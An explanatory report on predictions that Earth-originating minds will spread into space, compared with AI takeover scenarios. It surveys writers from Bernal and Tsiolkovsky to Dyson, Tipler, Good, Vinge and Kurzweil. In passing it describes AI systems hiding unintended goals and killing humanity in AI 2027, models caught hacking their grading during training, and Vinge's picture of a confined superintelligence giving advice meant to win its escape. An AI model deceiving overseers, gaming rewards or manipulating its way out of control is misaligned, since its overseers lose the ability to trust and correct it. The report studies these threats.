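# The spread of intelligence beyond Earth: posthuman futures and AI takeover scenarios compared

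## What are the two kinds of prediction, and which terms do they need?

For about a century, scientists, philosophers and novelists have predicted that minds originating on Earth will spread into space. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal speculated about space colonies and rebuilt human bodies. In the fullest version, such minds settle the Solar System, then other star systems, and finally other galaxies. They might be altered humans, copies of human minds running on computers, or machines that are not copied from any human mind.

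A younger group of writers, most of whom study artificial intelligence (AI), warn instead that AI systems could take control of the future from humans by force, by deception, or because people hand over one task after another until they no longer make any important decisions.

Where minds will go and who will be in control are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The two predictions are easy to mistake for one because they often appear in the same story.

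### Four possible outcomes

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), contains both predictions. It describes an American company whose AI systems automate AI research, acquire goals their makers never intended, and hide those goals. In the "race" ending, the United States gives these systems more and more authority, and robot factories multiply. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and by 2035 its machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun.

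The scenario has a second ending, in which the company slows down and regains control of its AI, and a committee of company leaders and officials ends up with power over the future. Rockets launch and expansion follows in both endings, so a reader who knew only that the rockets had left could not tell who had won.

"Human control" here means only that some humans, however few, still decide what happens, so even a committee ruling the world counts.

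AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since described a future it would recommend. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay machines far beyond human ability from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the epilogue turns the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent property rights over the cosmos, with some people buying up other people's galaxies. The critic would still be grateful for this future, and ranks it around the 95th to 99th percentile of how well things might go. So, at least in this scenario, humans can keep control and expand beyond Earth.

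People could lose control to AI without anyone leaving Earth. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If machines do the work more cheaply, the systems stop depending on people, and people lose much of their ability to steer them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens. This could happen without any AI plotting to take control. In the milder version, people stay rich while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

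In the remaining future, humans stay in charge and never leave the Solar System. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists threats that could wreck a galaxy-sized civilisation, such as machines that copy themselves and hunt down life. The civilisation would have to prevent every one of them. One participant in the essay's discussion thought the simplest argument against spreading was that "we have no idea what we're doing". As for staying in charge, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until its makers know how to build it safely. Humans could adopt such a treaty and also stay in the Solar System.

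| | Some humans keep control | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Minds spread through space** | AI Futures Project: governments delay the most powerful AI, and people later own galaxies | Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending: AI kills almost everyone, then expands |
| **Minds stay on or near Earth** | *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*: people decline to settle other stars because of the danger | Kulveit and colleagues: machines displace people from the economy, culture and the state |

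The table shows that neither claim implies the other, but they could still be correlated, and many writers think they are linked. One proposed link is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. If that is right, an AI that had taken control would probably want resources beyond Earth too. Expanding into space could also bring power. According to *how to make the future better*, a country or company that grabbed unowned resources in the Solar System could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority.

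### Names for the minds

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. In a question-and-answer guide for the World Transhumanist Association, Nick Bostrom (2003) uses the word for a movement that affirms "the possibility and desirability" of fundamentally improving the human condition. He also uses it for the study of the potential benefits and dangers of the technologies involved. He adds that people should remain free to refuse enhancement.

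A posthuman is a being descended from humans or made by them whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Bostrom lists three ways posthumans could arise. Biological humans could accumulate many changes to their bodies and brains. People could copy human minds onto computers, creating uploads, and then enhance the copies. Or engineers could build a completely synthetic AI.

Bostrom's definition of "posthuman" includes synthetic AI, so it covers both the machines that exterminate humanity in *AI 2027* and a healthy, brilliant 900-year-old who began life as an ordinary human. Bostrom also specifically warns against taking the word to imply that humans are gone. The phrase "posthuman future" alone therefore doesn't specify who is in control or whether anyone now alive has a place in that future.

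EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Posthuman* reports a much less demanding definition that Bostrom put forward in 2006, under which a being needs only one capacity well beyond the human maximum, in healthspan, cognition or emotion. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes posthumans as free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, and refers to them throughout as something "we can become". That wording fits enhanced humans and uploads better than it fits a machine built from scratch.

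Scholars in critical theory use "posthuman" differently, to challenge the humanist picture of a person as a single, autonomous, rational self with a fixed nature. Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) used the figure of the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to question where the human ends and the machine begins. N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), resisted the idea that information can do without a body, an idea that uploading depends on. Her title implies that we are already posthuman. Bostrom calls it a confusion to think that a new self-conception could make anyone posthuman, since on his account only radical changes to brains and bodies would do it. This report uses the word in his technological sense from here on.

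Postbiological intelligence is intelligence that runs on machines instead of living tissue. The term covers both uploads and AI, but not enhanced humans who are still flesh and blood. *The elephant at Starbase*, an essay in Mindplex, predicts that AI, not "flesh-and-blood humans", will found an interstellar civilisation. It also questions whether "artificial" is the right word for something that emerges through us. Readers who share that doubt may see no loss in the handover to AI, which others may see as the end of the human story.

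A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. A program that beats every human only at chess or mathematics does not qualify. Kokotajlo and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

The singularity is a predicted period in which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, outpaces human foresight or control. The usual mechanism is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. The definition requires a loss of only foresight or control, so people might fail to foresee what comes next and still control it. People also use the term loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", while describing a continuous exponential curve with no single tipping point. That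 description is compatible with humans remaining firmly in charge, so the term conveys little unless the speaker explains it.

AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over the future, against or without regard to what humans want. In the sudden version, an AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. A state, a company, or the committee in the second ending of *AI 2027* could also hold such an advantage. In gradual disempowerment, the slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there is no moment when one actor gains this advantage and no seizure of power, though humans may end up just as helpless.

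### Machines, distances and powers

Most accounts of expansion rely on a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. Writers also call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of machines that copy themselves. The idea appeals because the builders need to make only the first probe. After 37 doublings, there would be more than 100 billion probes, which is a common low estimate for the number of stars in the Milky Way.

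Nobody on Earth can supervise a colony many light years away, so whoever governs at the start would have to send a means of governing it along with the probes. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a suggestion from a supplement to *AI 2040* that every probe carry a superintelligent guard to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others.

The distances below are rounded standard astronomical values. A light year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The last column assumes a constant speed of a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any spacecraft has flown.

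| Span | Distance | Time for light | Time at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun to Earth | 150 million km | 8 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Sun to Neptune, the outermost planet | 4.5 billion km | 4 hours | under 2 days |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 light years | 4.2 years | 42 years |
| Across the disc of the Milky Way | about 100,000 light years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
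| Earth to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | about 2.5 million light years | 2.5 million years | 25 million years |

Proxima Centauri is nearly 9,000 times as far away as Neptune. Settling the planets and reaching the stars are therefore very different undertakings, though popular accounts tend to treat them as one.

Power is the other quantity to keep in mind. World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (6×10^20 joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Averaged over the year, that is about 1.9×10^13 watts. The sunlight that strikes the Earth carries about 1.7×10^17 watts, roughly 9,000 times as much. The Sun emits about 3.8×10^26 watts in total, roughly 20 trillion times present human use, and almost all of it passes the planets and goes into empty space.

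A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a vast number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever owned one would own the future, because Earth's entire economy could not compete with it.

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they use: a planet's (Type I), a star's (Type II) or a galaxy's (Type III). The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964, and Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps between the types with a formula:

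K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. Present human use gives K ≈ 0.73, and a complete Dyson swarm around the Sun gives K ≈ 2.06. Because the scale is logarithmic, this step represents a 20-trillion-fold increase in power.

World energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. At that rate, humans would need about 1,800 years to reach the Sun's output. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a robot economy that doubles in about a year. If its power use doubled as fast, the same increase would take 44 years. Neither figure is a forecast, since no growth rate holds forever. But much of the disagreement over whether expansion will happen this century or in the remote future comes from the different growth rates that authors assume.

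### What counts as evidence

Physics and astronomy bear directly on the first prediction. Astronomers have measured the distances and the Sun's output, and the speed of light limits how fast any expansion could happen. The energy needed can be calculated from known equations. A kilogram moving at a tenth of light speed carries about 4.5×10^14 joules, so a year of world energy supply, used with perfect efficiency, could accelerate about 1,300 tonnes to that speed. Astronomers can also look for swarms or probes that someone else has built. A sound probe design shows that a civilisation could send one, but physics can't establish whether any civilisation will want to.

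No comparable body of measurement exists for a takeover. People who predict one rely partly on arguments about what a capable system would do in pursuit of its goals, and partly on tests of existing AI systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI researchers found models hacking the grading system during training, and caught them in part because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. This is evidence about how models behave, but these models are far weaker than the systems in the scenario, and Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the literature has no consensus on what goals early human-level AI would have. The slow version of the prediction also draws on economic data. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, and that share would have to fall a long way before their prediction came true.

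## How have transhumanist and postbiological writers pictured minds leaving Earth?

Predictions that minds from Earth will settle space are older than computers and about as old as the theory of rocket flight. Writers disagree about who will go and why. Several also expected something else to displace ordinary humans, decades before anyone studied AI takeover.

### Altered humans

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial Russian schoolteacher, published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903. Historians place him among the Russian cosmists. An earlier cosmist, the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov, taught that humanity's common task was to bring every dead ancestor back to life by scientific means, and the resurrected would need other planets to live on. Tsiolkovsky's reasons for leaving were simpler. The Earth catches only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the Sun will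 one day go out. He expected the better part of humanity to move from star to star as each one died.

His travellers would differ from ordinary people. *Dreams of Earth and Sky* (1895) describes creatures that live in a vacuum and feed on sunlight, as plants do. He later argued that every atom can feel, if only faintly, and fares best inside a perfected being. He concluded that inferior forms of life, on Earth and elsewhere, should die out painlessly by ceasing to breed, which left no long-term place for people who stayed at home unimproved.

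Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) gives more practical detail. Space pilots would settle first, then scientists, then people who disliked life on Earth. They would hollow out an asteroid and use the material to build a globe about ten miles across, with a transparent skin to let in sunlight. Twenty or thirty thousand people might live inside, and they would need no more government than a modern hotel does. Like Tsiolkovsky, Bernal wanted to use the sunlight that misses the Earth. As the globes multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and asteroid material, until some colony set out for another star.

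Bernal thought that people would have to change before such a life could satisfy them. In what he called a fable, a person spends 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love, and then gives the body up. Surgeons move the brain into a short cylinder, supply it with blood, and wire its nerves to instruments and mechanical limbs. Brains could then connect to one another and form compound minds that outlive their members. Synthetic parts might eventually replace the brain cells. Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and concluded that these beings would be better suited to space than people with ordinary bodies, because they would need so little oxygen and food.

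Bernal doubted that everyone would take part. Scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, might come to run the world through advisory bodies and keep everyone else in "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". By the time the majority noticed that something terrible had happened, it would be too late to interfere. Bernal thought altered and unaltered humans might be unable to share a world, in which case the altered beings would reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. In a gentler outcome, the altered beings would leave for space, and the Earth would become a "human zoo" whose managers were so skilful that the inhabitants never noticed them. People lose control in these scenarios without any AI, partly through the slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

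Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance", with no calculation behind the figure. He thought the species would be held together by science's need to recruit talent from the whole population and by scientists' loyalty to the rest of humanity, but he expected both to weaken. *new man*, a hostile commentary, questions the earlier step of putting the brain in a cylinder. Bernal had conceded that unaltered people might control the same responsive machines from outside, so it is unclear what this step gains. He answered that the natural body must become the limiting factor sooner or later, but offered little argument for it.

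The British philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon followed eighteen human species over two billion years in *Last and First Men* (1930). Disaster drives their migrations more than curiosity does. The Moon's slow fall towards the Earth forces one species to move to Venus, where it exterminates the natives, and a change in the Sun forces a later one to move to Neptune. In an episode that closely resembles an AI takeover, the third species builds giant brains to think for it. The brains, though made of living tissue rather than machinery, come to rule their makers and then nearly wipe them out.

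### Machine descendants

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined replacing the living brain entirely. He extrapolated the growth of computing and expected supercomputers to match the brain's processing power by about 2010, and personal computers to do so by about 2030. People could join the machines by uploading their minds. In his account, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that reproduces the layer's behaviour. The patient switches back and forth between tissue and program to check for any difference. The surgeon then removes the layer and starts on the next, continuing until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

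Moravec expected the machines to design their own successors and spread outward from the Sun, "converting nonlife into mind". Humans would live off the machines' labour for a time and then fade away. He described the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and was content with this because he regarded the machines as our children. He argued that if humanity refused this course, a plague, an asteroid or the ageing Sun would eventually destroy it. He also thought that immense simulators might bring back the dead, which had been Fedorov's project. Some people would call the replacement of humans by machines an AI takeover and others an inheritance, depending on whether the humans had agreed to it, but Moravec did not make their agreement a condition.

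Steven Dick, an American astronomer and historian of science, arrived at the idea of machine intelligence in 2003 by asking what alien civilisations would be like. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, summarises Dick's "Intelligence Principle": a technical culture will keep developing to increase its knowledge. In a long-lived species, that process may replace biological intelligence with machine intelligence. The argument depends largely on how old civilisations are. Electronic computers are less than a century old. Ellery cites an estimate that the median civilisation in the galaxy, if there are any, is about 1.7 billion years old. A culture that had spent even a thousandth of that time improving its own intelligence would probably no longer be biological.

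Dick called the result a postbiological universe. His reasoning applies to Earth too, but the principle generalises from one unfinished example, our own civilisation, because nobody has observed another. A culture might also value something more than knowledge. Ellery worries that a superintelligence able to act in the physical world could compete for resources with the people who share its planet, and he takes this as a reason to develop space technology soon.

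The British astronomer Martin Rees shortens the timescale to centuries in *On the Future* (2018). He does not expect mass emigration, because nowhere else in the Solar System is as comfortable as even the worst places on Earth. A few adventurers might still settle on Mars. They would be badly adapted to it and beyond the reach of regulators on Earth, so they would have the motive and the freedom to redesign themselves with genetic engineering and implants. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) reports Rees's speculation that machines directing their own improvement could replace Darwinian evolution, and would do so sooner away from Earth.

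In Rees's account, leaving Earth helps to produce the posthumans, whereas Moravec's machines develop first and then leave. The people who stay behind also fare better in Rees's account, since they can regulate enhancement on Earth and carry on. They can do so only as long as the settlers, or their machines, have neither the wish nor the power to interfere with Earth.

### How Dyson made finite energy last forever

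The other stars will also burn out in about 10^14 years, so anyone who expects minds to outlive the Sun has to explain what will power them after that. In 1969, Rees studied one possible end, a universe that stops expanding and collapses. Prospect's *The science of eternity* describes how light from onrushing stars would heat the sky until it was hotter than the stars' interiors, destroying the stars. Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, agreed that nobody could survive this collapse and instead considered a universe that expands and cools forever.

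Dyson adopted the working hypothesis that consciousness depends only on the brain's structure, not its material, and called himself a philosophical optimist for doing so. Under this hypothesis, minds could move into bodies suited to the cold, and he suggested a sentient computer or a vast cloud of charged dust grains. If consciousness depends on the brain's material instead, life needs liquid water and constant warmth, and a finite supply of energy must run out.

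Dyson next assumed a scaling law. If someone copied a creature and its surroundings exactly, but with every energy reduced by the same factor, the copy would be proportionally colder and slower and would notice no difference. He found this plausible because the basic equation of quantum mechanics links energy and time, but he admitted that no experiment could test it.

The saving comes from the way heat and temperature are related. Each moment of experience produces a fixed amount of entropy, or disorder, which the creature must get rid of as waste heat. At half the temperature, getting rid of the same entropy takes half the energy. Each thought also takes twice as long, so the creature's power consumption falls to a quarter:

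power = k f Q T²

Here T is the creature's temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and f is a constant chosen to give about one moment of experience per second at 300 kelvin (27 °C). Q is the entropy per moment, which Dyson called the creature's complexity. A human body gives off about 200 watts, which makes Q about 10^23 bits. For the whole species he used 10^33 bits, which counts the bodies of ten billion people but not their machines.

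If the creature cools steadily, with its temperature inversely proportional to the age of the universe, its total number of thoughts grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which has no upper limit. The total energy they use grows like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never reaches 2, so the creature could go on thinking forever using a finite amount of energy.

This simple version fails because of waste heat. The most heat that a body with a given number of electrons can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square. Below some temperature, it produces heat faster than it can radiate it. For a society as complex as present humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere, that limit is about 10^-21 kelvin. Because the society can't get any colder than this, it has a minimum rate of energy use and eventually runs out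 of energy.

Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate for longer and longer stretches while its radiators keep shedding heat. In his worked example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall in proportion to t^(-3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The figures below follow from his formulas.

| Age of the universe (now = 1) | Temperature while awake | Share of time awake | Average power (now = 1) | Total experienced time (now = 1) |
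|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | all | 1 | 1 |
| 10^8 | 0.3 K | a thousandth | 10^-9 | 100 |
| 10^16 | 0.0003 K | a millionth | 10^-18 | 10,000 |
| 10^24 | 0.0000003 K | a billionth | 10^-27 | 1,000,000 |

In Dyson's scenario, experienced time never stops growing, yet the total energy used stays finite. A society as complex as humanity would need about 6×10^30 joules to last forever from now. Dyson equated this to eight hours of the Sun's output, but the modern value for that output makes it closer to four and a half. If the same society stayed at its present temperature and pace, that energy would last only about eight times the present age of the universe.

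An immortal society would also need somewhere to keep its memories. Digital storage made from a finite number of atoms eventually fills up, and Dyson thought immortality hardly worthwhile if people had to erase memories of their origins to make room for new experience. He proposed analogue records, such as the angle between two receding stars, which later observers could measure to ever more decimal places. He had no idea how a low-temperature being would replace muscles, nerves or eyes. He claimed only that endless life does not obviously contradict the known laws of physics.

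### Why an accelerating universe defeats the plan

In 1998 two teams of astronomers, measuring the brightness of distant exploding stars, found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that does not thin out as space expands. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman worked out how this would affect Dyson's society.

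A cosmological constant surrounds every observer with a horizon, which Krauss and Starkman put at about 18 billion light years away. No signal sent from beyond it will ever arrive. Quantum theory implies that the observer detects faint radiation at a constant temperature, which is about 2×10^-30 kelvin for the energy density Krauss and Starkman use. A society could cool itself below that temperature only with refrigerators, which would use more energy than they saved.

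Dyson's argument requires the energy used per thought to keep falling, which it cannot do once a society reaches this minimum temperature. Sleeping longer then spreads the remaining thoughts over more time but does not increase their number. The horizon also limits how much energy the society can ever collect, so it can have only a finite number of thoughts.

Acceleration rules out the eternal survival Dyson described, but civilisations could still last far longer than the stars. On the schedule in Dyson's example, the society would reach the minimum temperature only after roughly 10^96 years. Krauss and Starkman put the relevant times at more than 10^50 to 10^100 years, and note that matter may prove unstable before then.

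Krauss and Starkman also argue that hibernation would fail in any universe that expands forever. Sleepers need an alarm clock, which uses energy and must eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. More generally, they argue that a finite system cannot keep having new thoughts forever, because erasing memories or giving off heat leaves it in a lower energy state, and it has only a limited number of lower states.

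Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, accept the result for a true cosmological constant but dispute that it holds in general. If dark energy (whatever drives the acceleration) thins out as space expands, the horizon grows and its radiation keeps cooling. In the simplest such models, the radiation cools faster than Dyson's society needs to, so his plan works again. They suggest that a growing horizon also keeps making lower energy states available, though they call this speculative. Even then, a finite system holds a finite number of memories, so no individual could continue forever, though life might.

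Dyson's idea that life could last forever therefore depends on whether dark energy is exactly constant. In 2025 the collaboration running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a telescope survey in Arizona, reported hints that it is weakening, but the evidence fell short of the standard physicists require for a discovery.

The universe's accelerating expansion also gives long-lived minds a reason to hurry. Krauss and Starkman calculate that everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will be undetectable in a little over two trillion years. *Forecast for the Next Eon* concludes that a civilisation could still survive for a very long time if it starts early, so it should begin settling other stars and galaxies soon.

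### Tipler's Omega Point

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the American physicist Frank Tipler argued instead that the universe will collapse and that life will flourish because of it. He called the final state the "Omega Point", a name he took from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

According to Tipler's (2007) *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, gravitational energy is negative and falls without limit as a closed universe shrinks towards zero size. The energy available for use can therefore rise without limit while the total stays at zero. Minds could then think faster and faster, fitting an infinite number of thoughts into the finite time left. Dyson had rejected this possibility because it would need infinite energy, but Tipler replied that the collapse provides it. With unlimited computing power, these last minds could also simulate everyone who had ever lived,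 which Tipler offered as a scientific form of resurrection.

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) points out that Tipler's theory needs a universe that collapses, and that the 1998 discovery of acceleration counts against a collapse. It also quotes the cosmologist George Ellis, who had already called Tipler's book a "masterpiece of pseudoscience". Tipler had also offered a test of the theory. According to The Big Questions' *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (2011), he predicted that the Higgs boson, then undiscovered, would have a mass of about 220 gigaelectronvolts, give or take 10%. Physicists found it in 2012 at about 125 gigaelectronvolts.

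Tipler kept the theory. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, he says he predicted a period of acceleration but placed it in the contracting phase, which he calls "The worst mistake of my life!" In the 2007 paper he still maintains that the laws of physics require a closed universe, and he attributes the present acceleration to the excess of matter over antimatter. No observation has shown that the expansion will reverse.

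His views on who will leave Earth do not depend on the Omega Point. The Sun will swallow the planet within about six billion years, so any descendants who want to survive must leave, "whether they are silicon machines or the more familiar DNA devices". He expected them to take apart planets and even stars for material. He compared them to a horde of locusts, and thought no government could restrain them across a galaxy.

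Tipler also considered the fear that the self-replicating probes in his argument about the absence of aliens might escape their makers' control. He answered that we should regard intelligent probes as our "mind children", and that we cannot control our biological descendants either. In the far future, he wrote, those descendants "won't be Homo sapiens". His reply is fair over the millions of years in which species change, but it offers little to people who might lose control to machines within their own lifetimes.

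## What do singularity writers expect to happen beyond Earth?

Singularity writers expect greater-than-human intelligence within decades, whereas Dyson and Tipler considered minds in the remote future. Most of the singularity writers' argument concerns how quickly machines could improve. Those who also predict expansion into space expect it to happen after greater-than-human intelligence arrives.

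### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has five steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
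2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, so an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

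Good estimated the cost of the first step twice, without offering a calculation either time. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he suggested that the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's intelligence would cost only slightly more than one with an ordinary baby's. In 1965 he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money.

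The third step has a gap, because a machine that outperforms any single engineer might still be less capable than the thousands of engineers who built it. Many copies working together could perhaps make up the difference. The fourth step also works only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, capability grows without limit. But if the first redesign adds half of the original ability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, the machines never reach double their original ability. Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely. He also considered a selfish machine that refused to design its own replacement, but said it could improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

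The fifth step makes human control a condition, but Good never argued that it would be met. The condition is demanding because the machine has to be cooperative before it has told anyone how to control it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to confer by satellite and join together, which he called a possible route to world government.

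Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion or more to the world, and a few pages later Good suggests that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He concedes that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. In 1962 he had guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but by 1965 he thought only that it was more likely than not to happen by 2000.

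None of the five steps involves space. A writer who argues that Good's intelligence explosion would lead to expansion into space has to add that the machines, or the people directing them, would want resources beyond Earth and could reach them.

### Why Vinge stopped at the singularity

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its best-known name. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. People might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Vinge extrapolated from the steady progress of hardware and expected greater-than-human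 intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people assumed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 were up to ten billion times too weak. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, leaving people with some very powerful machines but none that ever became aware.

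Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, because any country that banned advances in automation would only ensure that someone else got them first. He also rejected Good's hope of a docile machine, writing that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. For every week the masters experience, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to come up with advice that looks helpful but leads to escape. Strict built-in rules might make a machine safe, but he expected them to also make it less able, so competitors would build machines without them.

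Vinge considered human extinction possible, but not the most frightening outcome. Superhuman minds might keep human-level minds as components, some used only to process signals and others so single-minded that we would now consider them insane. He had hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building AI, because humans would then take part in the change. But enhanced people would keep instincts that evolved for deadly competition, and a machine built from scratch might be kinder. The best outcome he could imagine was for humans to become their own successors and treat unaltered people well.

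Vinge said very little about what happens beyond Earth, because he thought nobody living before a singularity could predict what the minds that came after it would do with the planets. Science-fiction writers had once thought the future would only become unknowable millions of years ahead, in an age of galactic empires. Vinge thought even interplanetary empires were beyond what people could predict.

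### Kurzweil's six epochs

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, accepts that it will be hard to predict what follows the singularity, but he still describes what he expects. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) opens with a chapter, *The Six Epochs*, which treats all of history as the growth of patterns of information. Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create the next.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
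|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human technology that has absorbed the methods of biology, including the brain's |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

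Kurzweil argues that the sequence is speeding up by plotting the gaps between milestones such as the first cells, the first tools and the personal computer. The gaps shrink steadily in fifteen lists compiled by different people, which he takes as proof that the pattern doesn't depend on his own selection. The lists could still share a bias, because anyone compiling one knows more about recent events and finds more of them worth including.

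The fifth epoch begins with the singularity. Kurzweil expects humans and machines to merge gradually, starting with implants that treat disease, so there would be no single moment when people are replaced. Microscopic robots put in the bloodstream for medical reasons would later connect to nerve cells and help with memory and thought. The biological part of a person's mind would stay roughly the same size while the artificial part kept growing, becoming billions of times more capable by the 2040s. Kurzweil dislikes the word "posthuman" for the result and asks how many tiny robots someone would need in the brain to stop being human, but the merged beings would still meet Bostrom's definition of the term.

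Kurzweil has kept to this plan for two decades. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his repeated predictions that an AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and that merging with machines will multiply human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. The extract from *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) published by the bookseller Ex Libris repeats the argument for merging. Nerve cells operate at a few hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion, so computers could add faster and deeper layers to the brain's cortex. According to a Cato Institute review, the 2024 book puts the start of the fifth epoch at the end of this decade. Kurzweil mostly assumes that merging would keep people in control, but that is a separate question. His 2005 chapter quotes Good's argument but stops just before the condition that the machine be docile.

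In the sixth epoch, intelligence turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as physics allows. In Kurzweil's (2005) account in *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, engineers first shrink components until they approach the physical limits. They then build more computers from common materials on Earth, such as carbon, and turn to the rest of the Solar System when those run short. Finally, tiny self-replicating robots leave for other stars at close to the speed of light, and their software follows by radio or laser.

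### The growth model and the speed of light

Kurzweil calls the underlying trend the law of accelerating returns. His mathematical argument for it appears in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Let V be the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

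V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here t is time, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge grows in proportion to how much of it there already is, as money does at compound interest, so it doubles at regular intervals of 0.69/(c₁c₂). If computing power doubles every year, c₁c₂ is about 0.69 per year.

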